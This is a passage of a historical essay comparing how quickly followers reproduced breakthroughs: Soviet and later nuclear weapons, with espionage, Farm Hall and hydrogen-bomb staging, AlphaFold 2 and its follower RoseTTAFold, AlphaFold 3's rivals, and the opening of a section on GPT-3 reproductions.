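The first Soviet bomb was, in its main features, a copy of the American plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Khariton, who ran the Soviet weapons laboratory, told Holloway that he and Kurchatov chose the American design because they were under pressure to build a bomb quickly. They also expected severe punishment if the test failed, and this was the design they knew most about.

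The Soviet team had to repeat the experimental work that made implosion succeed, even though it was copying the American bomb. Fuchs gave a detailed description of the bomb in June 1945, but Khariton's team checked everything for itself because it couldn't be sure the description was right. Beria set up parallel laboratories to check the spies' information, and a separate group of German specialists worked as a reserve in case the Soviet scientists failed. The intelligence did save the Soviet team from pursuing the plutonium gun, which had been a dead end for the Americans.

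The Soviet Union also needed material for the bomb, which a design could not supply. In 1945 it had about five tonnes of uranium and few known deposits, and the plutonium reactor alone would need 150 tonnes of uranium and 365 tonnes of very pure graphite. After the war, Khariton and a colleague found German uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov credited it with saving a year on the experimental reactor. More than 250 teams then searched the Soviet Union for ore, and mines in East Germany supplied much of the uranium the early project used.

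Extracting the plutonium was just as hard. Soviet chemists expected their process to improve the plutonium's purity by a factor of a million, but it achieved a factor of only 860, and they had to redevelop it from scratch. Liya Sokhina, a young chemist at the plant, remembered that most of the plutonium went out with the waste or settled on the ceiling as dust. She collected some of it from the rafters with a brush and a bag, without a mask or gloves. She said the workers had help from American secrets and the Smyth Report, but still had to do "the hard, dangerous work of actually producing plutonium".

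Vladimir Barkovsky, who handled technical intelligence at the Soviet spy station in London during the war, made a similar distinction at the reunion. His service had contacts in the American plants but found it nearly impossible to steal the practical details of processing fuel, working the metal and making the weapon. Ryle called such skills knowing-how. Enrichment was also difficult, and the Soviet Union produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holloway says that if the uranium had been available sooner, the first Soviet bomb would have been a gun-type uranium bomb.

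On 24 September 1951, Soviet designers tested a bomb of their own design. It had half the diameter and two-thirds of the weight of their copy of the American bomb, used less uranium and plutonium, and gave twice the yield. According to Reed and Kramish, they began work on it once they had the copy, which suggests that they needed only about two years. Their success is good evidence of skill, but by then they had a working bomb to learn from and a supply of plutonium, so it doesn't show that they could have had their own design ready in 1949.

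The Soviets did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until the summer of 1949, so even a perfect design could not have produced a test much earlier. Copying a design brought the test forward only if their own design would not have been ready by then.

### How much time espionage saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet Union run from very little to about three years. Carnegie Quarterly reports that, on "the best estimates", the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. The Federation of American Scientists puts the saving at about two years, "according to some estimates". Gordin suggested a smaller saving when he answered a question after a talk at the Carnegie Council. He said that open sources had taken the Soviet project most of the way and that it would probably have succeeded "in not much longer" without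 spies. In the symposium on his book, however, he says that he avoids speculating about how history might have gone.

In *Why spy?*, Wellerstein (2015), a historian of nuclear secrecy, doubts that anyone can put a good number on how much espionage helped the Soviet project, because Soviet scientists redid the work independently. He adds that most of the labour of making a bomb goes into producing the uranium or plutonium, and the Soviet project had to work out most of that for itself. Barton Bernstein, another contributor to the symposium, finds it similarly unclear how much the Smyth Report sped up the Soviet bomb, since important parts of the story remain secret.

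The Russians who took part are not neutral witnesses. Holloway's *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (1996) describes a bitter dispute in Russia between scientists and intelligence services over who deserved the credit. At the reunion, speakers repeatedly said that they had worked without foreign intelligence. Reed and Kramish ask how they would have known, since so few people saw the documents. Barkovsky's testimony is more interesting because he was on the intelligence side but gave much of the credit to the scientists. He said that espionage had saved time but that Soviet scientists had solved the scientific problems, although Reed and Kramish suspected he was being gallant.

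An estimate that espionage saved the Soviet project about two years seems reasonable, but it comes from expert judgement, not calculation. It also doesn't measure the value of the demonstration, because accounts of a Soviet project without spies all assume that its scientists still knew about Hiroshima.

### The American forecasts

American officials and scientists spent four years trying to predict when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects their forecasts, including several by General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project.

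| Forecaster | Date of forecast | When the Soviet Union would have a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | September 1945 | In 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace |
| Groves | October 1945 | In 5 to 20 years, depending on effort |
| Szilard | October 1945 | In perhaps 6 years |
| Groves | November 1945 | In 15 to 20 years if done in secret, more likely 20 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | In perhaps 2 years |
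| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | In 5 years |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | In 1952 at the earliest, possibly not before 1970 |
| Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 |

Most of these dates were too late. Groves knew more about the American project than anyone else, but his forecasts were among the worst. As an engineer, he thought the main obstacle was industry, and he had a low opinion of Soviet industry. He also knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. The figure was secret, so he could not use it to defend his forecast in public. It was also misleading, because few people had looked for uranium before the war, and uranium turned out to be fairly common.

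Gordin argues that Groves was right about what would slow the Soviet project. Uranium was scarce, heavy industry was in ruins, and civilians needed the same resources. But Groves did not allow for how far Stalin would go to overcome these obstacles. Stalin used forced labour, seized factories from Central and Eastern Europe, and showed little regard for what civilians went without. The physicists' predictions were closer because they thought the science was manageable and knew how good their Soviet colleagues were. They underrated the industrial problem, but Stalin's methods made this mistake matter less.

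The forecasts also left out spying. Most forecasters didn't know about it, and Groves, who knew the most, seems to have ignored it. The forecasters also didn't know when the Soviet project had started, and they didn't agree on what counted as having a bomb. Answering "five years" became a habit, and people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1949.

Kurchatov made the opposite error. He first promised a bomb for 1947, and Beria had to tell Stalin that the project would miss the date. The test came two years behind that schedule, but still early enough to shock Washington.

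These errors are poor evidence for the value of an existence proof, because all the forecasters in the table knew that a bomb was feasible and that the Soviet government knew it too. They disagreed about how hard it would be to build one and how many resources a dictator would commit. The forecast by Bethe and Seitz is still useful for comparison. Five years from 1946 is 1951, and the estimate in *Carnegie Quarterly* gives about the same date for a Soviet bomb without espionage. The two physicists assumed a project without spies and may have been nearly right about how long it would take, though the match could be a coincidence.

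### Knowing the answer did not make the work faster

The Manhattan Project took about three and a half years. Gordin notes that in almost eighty years no later nuclear state has built a bomb in less time. All of them knew that a bomb was possible, and each had more published physics to work from than the one before. If knowing it was possible had solved half the problem of how to build one, and solving that problem had been most of the work, at least one of them should have been faster.

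The Soviet project took four years from Stalin's decree to its first bomb test. The United States needed 31 months to get from its first reactor to its first bomb test, and the Soviet Union needed 32. If the Manhattan Project took 42 months in all, the Americans spent about 11 months on the stage before the first reactor. The Soviet project spent 16 months on that stage after the decree, even though a small team had been at work since 1943. Knowing that a bomb could be built should have helped most at this stage, but a lack of uranium is one likely reason the Soviet project took longer.

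The Soviet project could have saved effort even though it took about as long as the American one. The war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet people and wrecked the western part of the country, and the Soviet Union had a much smaller industrial base than the United States. Without the demonstration, the published report and the spies, the project would presumably have taken longer. Later nuclear states also had smaller economies than the United States did. The Soviet government also used some of what it might have saved to go faster and reduce the risk of failure, by working on both plutonium and enriched uranium, as the Americans had, and paying for the reserve team of Germans.

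The clearest change after Hiroshima was how much Stalin was willing to spend on the bomb. The project had about 1,000 people in early 1945 and grew several hundredfold by 1951. Some of that growth would probably have come with peace anyway, since Stalin also invested heavily in rockets, radar and jet engines after the war. But other countries had shown during the war that those technologies worked, so we can't infer from his spending on them how much he would have spent on a bomb that nobody had built.

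## German physicists at Farm Hall and the hydrogen bomb

Soviet scientists had a published report and stolen documents as well as the news of Hiroshima, so their project can't show how much the news alone helped. Ten German scientists heard the same news in an English country house, with no documents. The hydrogen bomb is a second comparison, because four countries followed the United States and, as far as anyone has shown, none of them had the plans for the American weapon that worked.

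### Eight days at Farm Hall

From July 1945 to January 1946 the British held the ten men at Farm Hall, a mansion near Cambridge, and recorded them with hidden microphones. The ten included Otto Hahn, a chemist who had helped discover fission, and Werner Heisenberg, the leading physicist in Germany's wartime uranium project. The project never became a full bomb programme. In June 1942 its scientists told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, that a bomb would take at least three to five years with the resources they had. After that they worked mainly on a small reactor.

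Shortly before dinner on 6 August, the British officer in charge told Hahn that the BBC had reported an atomic bomb. *Transcript of Surreptitiously Taped Conversations among German Nuclear Physicists at Farm Hall* (German History in Documents and Images) records Heisenberg's reaction: "I don't believe a word of the whole thing." *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) gives further extracts. Heisenberg asked whether the announcement had used the word "uranium", and suggested that some dilettante in America had bluffed the authorities. He thought a bomb would take tons of pure uranium-235, and he doubted that anyone could have separated so much. Hahn objected that Heisenberg used to say 50 kilograms. Heisenberg wouldn't commit himself, but he said that if the Americans had used uranium-235, "we should be able to work it out properly".

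The official announcement at nine o'clock ended the physicists' doubt. The broadcasts also gave clues, so even these listeners knew more than the fact that a bomb had worked. The men discussed a budget of £500 million and a workforce of 180,000, and inferred that the Americans had separated isotopes on an enormous scale. Paul Harteck, who had worked on heavy water and reactor design, guessed that they had used huge numbers of mass spectrographs. Bernstein and Cassidy note that the Manhattan Project did produce its first highly enriched uranium this way.

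Late that evening Heisenberg tried to explain the bomb to Hahn. He admitted that he had "never worked it out", then estimated that a bomb would need about a ton of uranium-235. His method was wrong in principle because it in effect ignored the build-up of new neutrons inside the uranium, as a letter in The New York Review of Books explains. On 14 August he gave the others a lecture with a roughly correct theory. McCauley (2024), in *Heisenberg's 1939 reactor theory, Serber's 1943 Los Alamos Primer*, found Heisenberg's results close to those Robert Serber had reached at Los Alamos in 1943, although Heisenberg knew one important measurement only to within a factor of five.

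### What Heisenberg had known before

Heisenberg needed eight days, but he was building on earlier work. According to McCauley, the formula in his lecture was identical to one he had derived for a reactor in 1939 and partly misinterpreted at the time. His February 1942 talk to German research officials, reprinted in *A Lecture on Bomb Physics* (Heisenberg and Cassidy, 1995), shows that he also understood the basics of obtaining the material for a bomb.

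Historians disagree about whether Heisenberg had ever worked out how much material a bomb needed. Bernstein and Cassidy see no convincing evidence that he had done the calculation during the war. Paul Lawrence Rose goes further in a letter to Nature, *Heisenberg, the bomb and the historical record*, saying that the transcripts fully demonstrate Heisenberg's mistaken belief that a bomb needed tons. The journalist Thomas Powers thinks Heisenberg knew that it needed far less. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Powers says that Heisenberg told Hahn in 1941 that a few kilograms would be enough, but gave some officials a figure of about two tons. Powers adds that if American officials had believed the larger figure in 1942, there would have been no Manhattan Project.

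The best evidence for Powers's side is an anonymous report to the German army in early 1942, which put the amount at between 10 and 100 kilograms. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, argue that the estimate must have come from Heisenberg. They suggest that he knowingly gave too large a figure at Farm Hall because he hoped to use German research as a bargaining chip and suspected that the British were listening. This is hard to reconcile with his behaviour in July, when he laughed at the idea of hidden microphones. Gottstein (2016), in *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project*, offers a simpler explanation, that Heisenberg had made only a rough estimate and no longer had it in mind by 1945. Gottstein worked under Heisenberg after the war and writes in his defence, but his explanation fits both the 1942 report and Hahn's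 surprise.

Heisenberg's remarks leave unclear whether he had thought an American bomb was possible. On 6 August he said that about a year earlier he had told a Foreign Office contact, "with complete conviction", that it was not. The next day he said that in July 1944 he had told an SS official that it was absolutely possible. The record is also incomplete. Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall* (2022) explains that the British transcribed only the passages they thought important, reused the discs, and kept almost all the transcripts only in English translation.

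Whichever side is right, Heisenberg had most of the theory by 1939 but did not finish the calculation until the bombing of Hiroshima gave him a reason to. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had run the theoretical division at Los Alamos, concluded that Heisenberg had not been interested in a precise value and perhaps had not wanted to know it.

The lecture took him only a small part of the way to a bomb. A review of Mark Walker's *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024) points out that a bomb takes vastly more than this one calculation. The internees knew that, and when they asked each other why Germany had failed, they talked much about money and staff. Heisenberg said that in the spring of 1942 they would not have had the "moral courage" to ask the government for 120,000 men. Erich Bagge, who had worked on separating isotopes, said that if Germany had spent ten billion marks and failed, "all physicists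 would have had their heads cut off". He admired the Americans for risking so much. The German physicists had believed a bomb was possible in principle, but nobody could promise their government that the money would produce one.

They also tried to guess how fast the Soviet Union would follow. Heisenberg thought that Soviet physicists could build a bomb too, and that the only difficulty was separating isotopes. Two of his colleagues, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker and Karl Wirtz, decided that the Russians would need at least ten years, but the Russians needed four.

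### The spread of the hydrogen bomb

A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and uses a fission bomb to start it. To build a workable, very powerful weapon, designers needed a specific idea about staging, or how the fission explosion can set off a separate second part of the weapon. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found that idea at Los Alamos in early 1951.

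The Americans had already spent years on one hydrogen bomb design when President Truman ordered work on the weapon in January 1950. Within months, calculations showed that this design would not work. Klaus Fuchs knew only the failed design when he spied for the Soviet Union, so anything he told the Soviets about the hydrogen bomb was misleading. Bethe set out this history in a secret 1952 memorandum, which Hirsch and Mathews obtained and quoted in *The H-Bomb* (1990). He wrote that the successful design "came about by a series of accidents", and that the earlier calculations would have led nearly every scientist to abandon the programme. After the first American test, on 1 November 1952, scientists elsewhere knew that a working design existed, even if the calculations for their own designs were discouraging.

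The United States tested a second, more practical type of hydrogen bomb in March 1954. The table shows how long the four followers took after each of these tests, and after their own first fission bombs.

| Country | First two-stage hydrogen bomb | Years after the 1952 test | Years after the 1954 test | Years after its own first fission bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | November 1955 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 6.2 |
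| Britain | 1957–58 | about 5 | about 4 | about 5 |
| China | June 1967 | 14.6 | 13.3 | 2.7 |
| France | August 1968 | 15.8 | 14.5 | 8.5 |

Two of these dates depend on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. Many lists give 1953 for the Soviet Union, which would put it nine months behind the United States. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Sakharov's H-bomb* (1990) describes the 1953 device as a large fission bomb boosted by fusion, and puts the gap between corresponding designs at three years. For Britain, the London Review of Books' *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff* argues that one of the 1957 tests was very probably a large fission bomb too.

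A hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb, which China and France did not have until the 1960s, so the last column is the fairer comparison for them. The United States took 7.3 years from its first fission bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, without knowing that one could work. China and France both knew from the start that hydrogen bombs existed, yet China took less than three years and France took eight and a half. Bethe said he had no explanation for China's speed. One probable reason is that China put great effort into a hydrogen bomb from the beginning of its nuclear programme.

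### What followers could learn from fallout

An open-air test scatters debris around the world, and chemists can use the isotopes in that debris to infer some of the conditions inside the explosion. The country that runs the test cannot withhold this clue. Vannevar Bush urged the American government to postpone the 1952 test partly for this reason. He had led the panel that reviewed debris from the first Soviet atomic bomb, and that debris had revealed the type of bomb and how the Soviets had made it.

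Hirsch and Mathews argue that debris from the 1952 test may have given Soviet designers the essential idea. Bethe thought this was probable, and that three years was about the right time to analyse the debris and build a weapon. But he said "I can't prove it", and Hirsch and Mathews concede that nobody knows whether the Soviets used the information. A three-year interval would fit independent discovery just as well. In his memoirs, however, Andrei Sakharov, the leading Soviet designer, wrote that he and a colleague collected fresh snow after the test, hoping to find traces of the explosion, but a chemist poured the concentrated sample down the drain.

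The argument that the 1954 test influenced the Soviet design rests mostly on timing. Sakharov dated the Soviet version of the staging idea to the spring of 1954, soon after the American explosion in March, and recalled that several people in the Soviet theoretical groups seemed to have reached it at about the same time. News of such a powerful weapon could have led them to drop their older designs, and they could have learned more from the debris. But they could also have been close to the idea already. Sakharov's memoir isn't enough to decide between these explanations, because he had a stake in the answer.

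A letter in Physics Today's *Tales of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* relays a secondhand claim that the idea travelled in the opposite direction. It reports that Arnold Kramish, the co-author of the reunion report on the Soviet atomic bomb, strongly believed that intelligence about Soviet experiments had inspired Ulam.

The evidence about Britain is better. The United States regularly gave the British samples of Soviet debris. According to Bethe, British scientists told him in 1960 that debris from the 1955 Soviet test had given them the key idea. This is still second-hand, but the British had little reason to invent a story that reduced their own credit. By the time of that test, Britain had known for three years that a hydrogen bomb was feasible, and its government had decided in June 1954 to build one. If Bethe's account is right, British scientists still lacked the key idea at the end of 1955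 and found it by studying debris from another follower's bomb.

### Why France took so long

Pierre Billaud directed the French weapons laboratory at Limeil, near Paris, from 1962 to 1966, and later described the French hydrogen bomb project. By 1965 his staff knew that hydrogen bombs worked and what fuel they used. They knew roughly how large, heavy and powerful the American weapons in Europe were, and they had better computers than the Americans had used in the late 1940s. But he says the information was so cryptic that they did not know how to use it. They kept trying designs in which the two parts of the weapon were not properly separate.

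They also had very little support. The Defence Ministry refused to fund hydrogen bomb research because it wanted fission weapons for bombers, missiles and submarines first. In 1962 President de Gaulle seemed content to wait, remarking that such things took a lot of time. In January 1966 he demanded a test no later than 1968. The bomb had long been known to be feasible by then. De Gaulle had realised that China was likely to get one before France, and he feared that his successors would drop the project. His prime minister, Georges Pompidou, did not share his concern and asked, "What does it matter anyway?"

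In April 1967 Michel Carayol, a physicist at Limeil, worked out the staging idea that Teller and Ulam had found sixteen years earlier. Almost nobody took it up. Carayol had described it in a short note without stressing its importance, and other scientists had their own designs. Billaud admits that he, too, did not react well to it. In early September the laboratory's managers planned three tests for the following summer, two of older designs and one of Carayol's.

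Two weeks later, on 19 September, the French military attaché in London brought a message from Sir William Cook, who had directed British hydrogen bomb research in the 1950s. Cook had already hinted that the French should look for something simpler. The message was brief and included no precise calculations, but it was enough for a senior official to declare at once that Carayol's design was correct. Within two days the managers had redirected the test programme towards it. France tested its first hydrogen bomb on 24 August 1968.

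France was already pursuing the hydrogen bomb before Cook passed on the British hint. De Gaulle had made the bomb a priority twenty months earlier, Carayol had found the idea, and a test of his design was already scheduled. Billaud estimates that the hint saved one or two months. He wasn't at the meeting that received it, and he had a stake in showing that the French had solved the problem themselves, since a minister had named him as one of the three scientists most responsible. His estimate also assumes that the laboratory would quickly have recognised the older designs as inferior, which it had failed to do between April and September. The hint could well have saved more time, but it did not supply the idea. Billaud thinks that without Carayol's note the French would have had trouble understanding Cook's message and might have suspected a trick.

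His dates divide the eight and a half years into stages. For nearly six years, from the first French fission test to de Gaulle's demand, the government preferred other weapons. The search for the idea then took fifteen months, the idea went almost unused for another five, and building and testing the bomb took eleven. Knowing that a hydrogen bomb could work did little during the first six years, because the officials who controlled the money already knew it and wanted other weapons. It also didn't give the scientists at Limeil the missing idea, though it gave them good reason to keep looking after their own designs failed. Heisenberg had been much better placed to use the news from Hiroshima, because he already had the formula and the problem he solved in eight days needed neither a factory nor a government's approval.

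## Protein structure prediction after AlphaFold 2

Predicting the structure of proteins takes mainly computers and public data, so the effect of information alone is easier to see here than with nuclear weapons, whose builders also needed governments, factories and scarce materials. In late 2020 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, showed that a program could predict structures about as accurately as laboratory experiments. It gave a talk and released a short abstract, but published no full paper or code until 15 July 2021. In the seven and a half months between, a university group built a system that was nearly as accurate.

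### The task and the blind test

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Biologists can easily read the order of the amino acids, but working out the shape in a laboratory takes months or years. DeepMind's *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of proteins with known structures at around 100,000, compared with billions of known amino-acid sequences.

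Researchers had tried for half a century to compute a protein's shape from its sequence. In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but some may have been "predicting" structures they already knew, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). In 1994 a group led by John Moult of the University of Maryland therefore started a blind test called CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction. Every two years the organisers hand out the sequences of proteins whose structures nobody has released. Assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory structures, without knowing who submitted them.

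CASP's main score, GDT, runs from 0 to 100. It is the average of four percentages: the shares of the protein's amino acids that are within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their correct positions. (A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide.) A random guess scores about 20, and a prediction with the right overall shape scores about 50. CASP's organisers explain that above 90, the remaining differences are about the size of experimental errors.

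Progress in protein structure prediction largely stalled between 2002 and 2016, and some researchers wondered whether anyone would ever solve the problem. On the hardest proteins, the best scores rose from around 40 in 2016 to about 60 in 2018, when DeepMind entered its first AlphaFold. Smith (2020) reports in *AlphaFold advances protein folding research* that AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 overall in 2020. Its typical error in the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best group.

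The scores were so high that Nick Grishin, an assessor, said at a meeting in August 2020 that the group was either close to solving the problem or "they cheated somehow". The assessors did not yet know whose predictions they were looking at. Lupas and colleagues, who were also assessors, had data on a protein whose structure they had failed to work out for almost a decade. Nobody knew the structure, so it could not have been leaked. With AlphaFold 2's prediction they solved it readily. After that, followers had little reason to doubt the demonstration.

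### What the talk gave away

CASP scheduled John Jumper of DeepMind to speak for half an hour on 1 December 2020. Earlier that morning, two members of David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington had spoken about their method, trRosetta, which was the next best after AlphaFold 2.

AlQuraishi (2020), a researcher who followed the conference, complained in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* that Jumper's talk was "almost entirely devoid of detail". By contrast, he wrote, DeepMind's two talks in 2018 had given many groups enough detail to reproduce the first AlphaFold right away. Jumper's talk still contained some useful clues.

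Most prediction programs line up the sequences of related proteins. If two positions tend to mutate together, the amino acids there are probably in contact. Earlier programs reduced this alignment to summary statistics, used a neural network to estimate the distances between amino acids, and then, in a separate step, built a shape to fit those distances.

*Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021), from the Baker laboratory, lists five changes that DeepMind described at the conference. AlphaFold 2 worked from the alignment rather than from statistics derived from it. It replaced convolution, which mainly combines neighbouring points, with attention, a technique from language models that relates distant parts of a sequence. It processed the alignment and a map of distances in parallel, passing information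 between them. It refined the positions of the atoms directly, using a network that treats a protein the same way however it is turned in space. Finally, DeepMind trained the whole system end to end, using errors in the final shape to adjust every earlier step.

Some of these ideas were already public. AlQuraishi and another group had each built an end-to-end system, but neither system could compete with the best methods. Earlier in 2020, other researchers had published a network that handles rotation. A follower could have tried all of this without hearing Jumper's talk, but would have had less reason to expect it to work. The talk also weakened the rival theory that such accuracy might require simulating the physics of the molecule. AlQuraishi had thought this possible, and had not expected such accuracy until the end of the decade.

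DeepMind also said in its announcement that training had used roughly the equivalent of 100 to 200 graphics processors (GPUs) for a few weeks, which a well-supported university laboratory could hope to obtain. The company kept the detailed architecture, the measures of error that guided training, and several training techniques secret.

### Building RoseTTAFold

Minkyung Baek, a postdoctoral researcher in Baker's laboratory, led the attempt. Physics Today's *Deep learning opens up protein science's next frontiers* says that her team had "only a rough idea of the model's architecture". In Starkville Daily News' *Researchers match DeepMind's AlphaFold2 protein folding power*, Baker said that they had started from the talk's "high level concepts" and done a lot of brainstorming.

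The talk had narrowed the search, but Baek and colleagues still had to try different combinations of the five ideas. Using or leaving out each idea gives 32 combinations, before counting the many ways to connect the parts. Because there was no published method, the team also tested many different ways to pass information around the network.

The team's first success was a network with two parallel tracks, one for the alignment and one for distances, as in AlphaFold 2. It did considerably better than trRosetta. The team then moved from replication to emulation by adding a third track for the positions of atoms in space, so that the network could use a rough three-dimensional shape while it was still interpreting the alignment. As they understood AlphaFold 2, it worked on the three-dimensional shape only after it had finished processing the alignment and distances. The three-track version,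 RoseTTAFold, was the best they tested.

The laboratory trained RoseTTAFold for four weeks on 64 GPUs, or about 43,000 GPU-hours. Microsoft was among its funders, according to the Institute for Protein Design's *RoseTTAFold* (2021). Epoch AI estimates that the training run used about half as much compute as AlphaFold 2's. Both runs used at most a hundredth of GPT-3's training compute. The compute required therefore did not keep the follower out, whereas a shortage of uranium had held up Soviet physicists.

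RoseTTAFold was working at least two months before the paper appeared. On 15 May 2021, five and a half months after Jumper's talk, it entered CAMEO, a continuous blind test that uses structures as laboratories submit them to the public database. GeekWire dates the team's preprint to June. The final version came out in *Science* on 15 July, the same day as DeepMind's paper in *Nature*.

### How close it came

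| | AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy on the 2020 CASP proteins (TM-score, out of 100) | 90.2 | 80.3 |
| Training hardware | 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips, about 11 days | 64 V100 GPUs, 4 weeks |
| Estimated training compute | 3 × 10²¹ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Time for one prediction, as reported before July 2021 | Days on several GPUs | About 10 minutes on one GPU, after 1.5 hours of database searches |

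The TM-score, like GDT, measures how well two shapes match. Epoch AI read both averages off a chart in the *Science* paper, so they are approximate. The structures were public by the time of the comparison, so it was not a blind test for RoseTTAFold. In CAMEO, which was a blind test, RoseTTAFold beat every other participating server on 69 medium and hard proteins, but AlphaFold 2 did not take part.

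Baek and colleagues say plainly that RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, though some press reports overstated its performance. Kim, in *Korean Female Scientist Who Challenged Google's Pride*, wrote that it had surpassed AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold was still accurate enough to be useful, and the team used it to solve four structures from laboratory data on which earlier methods, including trRosetta, had failed. Its speed advantage was short-lived, because the version of AlphaFold 2 that DeepMind released in July needed only about a minute of GPU time for a protein of 384 amino acids.

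Baek and colleagues suggested that the remaining gap might be due to limited memory, which had restricted the size of their networks, or to DeepMind using a better architecture, better training objectives or more computation for each prediction. They also had to train on pieces of proteins totalling 260 amino acids because of limited memory. But DeepMind trained on pieces of 256 and later 384, so piece size probably explains little of the difference.

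DeepMind's paper suggests that missing techniques mattered more. AlphaFold 2 feeds its output back through the same network several times, a procedure DeepMind calls recycling. This improved accuracy markedly and added little training time. DeepMind also had a trained version predict about 350,000 structures, kept the most reliable predictions, and used them to train a new version from scratch, which also improved accuracy considerably. The Baker team had independently tried something close to recycling. It fed predicted structures back into RoseTTAFold as templates and got some better predictions, but could not reliably tell which ones were better.

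After the method became public, the team adopted both recycling and training on predicted structures in a second version, RoseTTAFold2, which Baek (2022) describes in the slides *Protein structure prediction*. The talk had thus given the team the main parts of a good design, and the paper supplied refinements that the team had not found, or had not got to work, in seven months.

### What would have happened without AlphaFold 2

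Baker and Baek both describe the result as a shock. In GEN's *Protein Design's AI Revolution*, Baker recalls an organiser phoning to say that somebody had done amazingly well "and it isn't you". Baek told Endpoints News, in *'They have shown that this is not some impossible thing'*, that she felt "like I just lost my job" as she watched DeepMind announce its success. In *David Baker* (2024), an interview for the Nobel Prize's website, Baker called AlphaFold 2 a "wake up call for me to the power of deep learning". He credited it with inspiring much of his laboratory's later work on designing new proteins.

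Baker was speaking on the day he shared the chemistry prize with Jumper and Hassabis, so his remarks may have been generous. His laboratory was already using deep learning in trRosetta, and in 2020 it had released a preprint on designing proteins with neural networks. The AlphaFold 2 demonstration seems to have changed how much the laboratory relied on deep learning, and which designs it tried first, more than whether it used deep learning at all.

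Baek and colleagues wrote that DeepMind's result also raised the question of whether such accuracy was possible "outside of a world-leading deep learning company". Portside reports that Jinbo Xu, another leading researcher in the field, suspected that DeepMind owed its success to its engineers and computing power. RoseTTAFold was a second existence proof because it showed that a small academic team could come close to DeepMind's accuracy.

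AlQuraishi's 2018 forecasts give a rough idea of the time saved. He expected a typical GDT score between 70 and 90 by the end of 2022, and scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s. RoseTTAFold averaged about 80 on a different scale. If that counts as within the first range, Baker's team was about a year and a half ahead of his forecast. One person's forecast is weak evidence, and AlQuraishi says he misjudged the problem. The field was also moving towards the same ideas, so someone might have combined them before long without DeepMind. Other groups were already applying attention to protein sequences, and the Chinese company Tencent had a strong prediction server in the 2020 contest.

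Much of what the team used existed before the talk. *Deep learning and protein structure modeling* (Baek and Baker, 2022) attributes the success of both systems to the tens of thousands of structures that biologists had solved over 50 years. Those structures were public, as were large databases of protein sequences. Baker's group also had more than two decades of experience with the problem. The clues in the talk were most useful to a follower that was already near the front. Other groups at the conference heard the same talk, but none of their servers on CAMEO matched RoseTTAFold the following spring.

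The case therefore shows what a small, expert team could do with clues about the method but without full instructions. It leaves open what the team would have done if it had learned only the scores.

### AlphaFold 3 and the drug design engine

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024. It predicts how proteins combine with other molecules, including DNA and potential drugs. The paper described the method in detail and included pseudocode, but not the code. Scientists could use the system only through a website with daily limits until November, when DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use.

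Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released Chai-1 on 9 September, four months after the AlphaFold 3 paper. On PoseBusters, a test of how accurately a program places small, drug-like molecules on a protein, the company reported a success rate of 77 per cent, against 76 for AlphaFold 3. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 in November and also reported accuracy at AlphaFold 3's level. Boltz-1 came out days after DeepMind's code, too soon for the code to have helped much. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, described its reproduction, Protenix, in January 2025 and reported comparable results.

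AlphaFold 3's followers had a published method to work from and roughly matched its accuracy in four to eight months. Baker's team, which had only a talk about AlphaFold 2, took between five and eight months and produced a less accurate model. Having the published method seems to have helped followers' accuracy more than their speed. The comparison is rough, because AlphaFold 3's followers included well-funded companies and all of them could build on AlphaFold 2's published code.

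Isomorphic has disclosed less about its next system, a drug design engine it announced in 2026 without publishing the method. According to GEN, the engine predicts how a protein changes shape when a drug binds to it and finds hidden pockets where a drug could attach. Isomorphic raised $2.1 billion in May. It is unclear whether anyone has matched the engine. Unless Isomorphic enters a blind test like CASP, rivals can compare their systems only with the results it chooses to publish.

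## Open and foreign reproductions of GPT-3 in 2021 and 2022

OpenAI published much more about its method when it announced GPT-3 in May 2020 than DeepMind revealed in its AlphaFold 2 talk that December, so GPT-3's followers had good instructions from the start. Their main difficulty was carrying them out. Copying GPT-3 took about 200 times as much training compute as Baker's laboratory used for RoseTTAFold.

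### What OpenAI showed and what it kept

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its kind. Training it took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 could often do a task without further training if the prompt included a few examples. Its predecessor, GPT-2, had 1.5 billion parameters and mostly lacked this ability, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86 per cent with examples in the prompt, compared with the previous record of 68 per cent.

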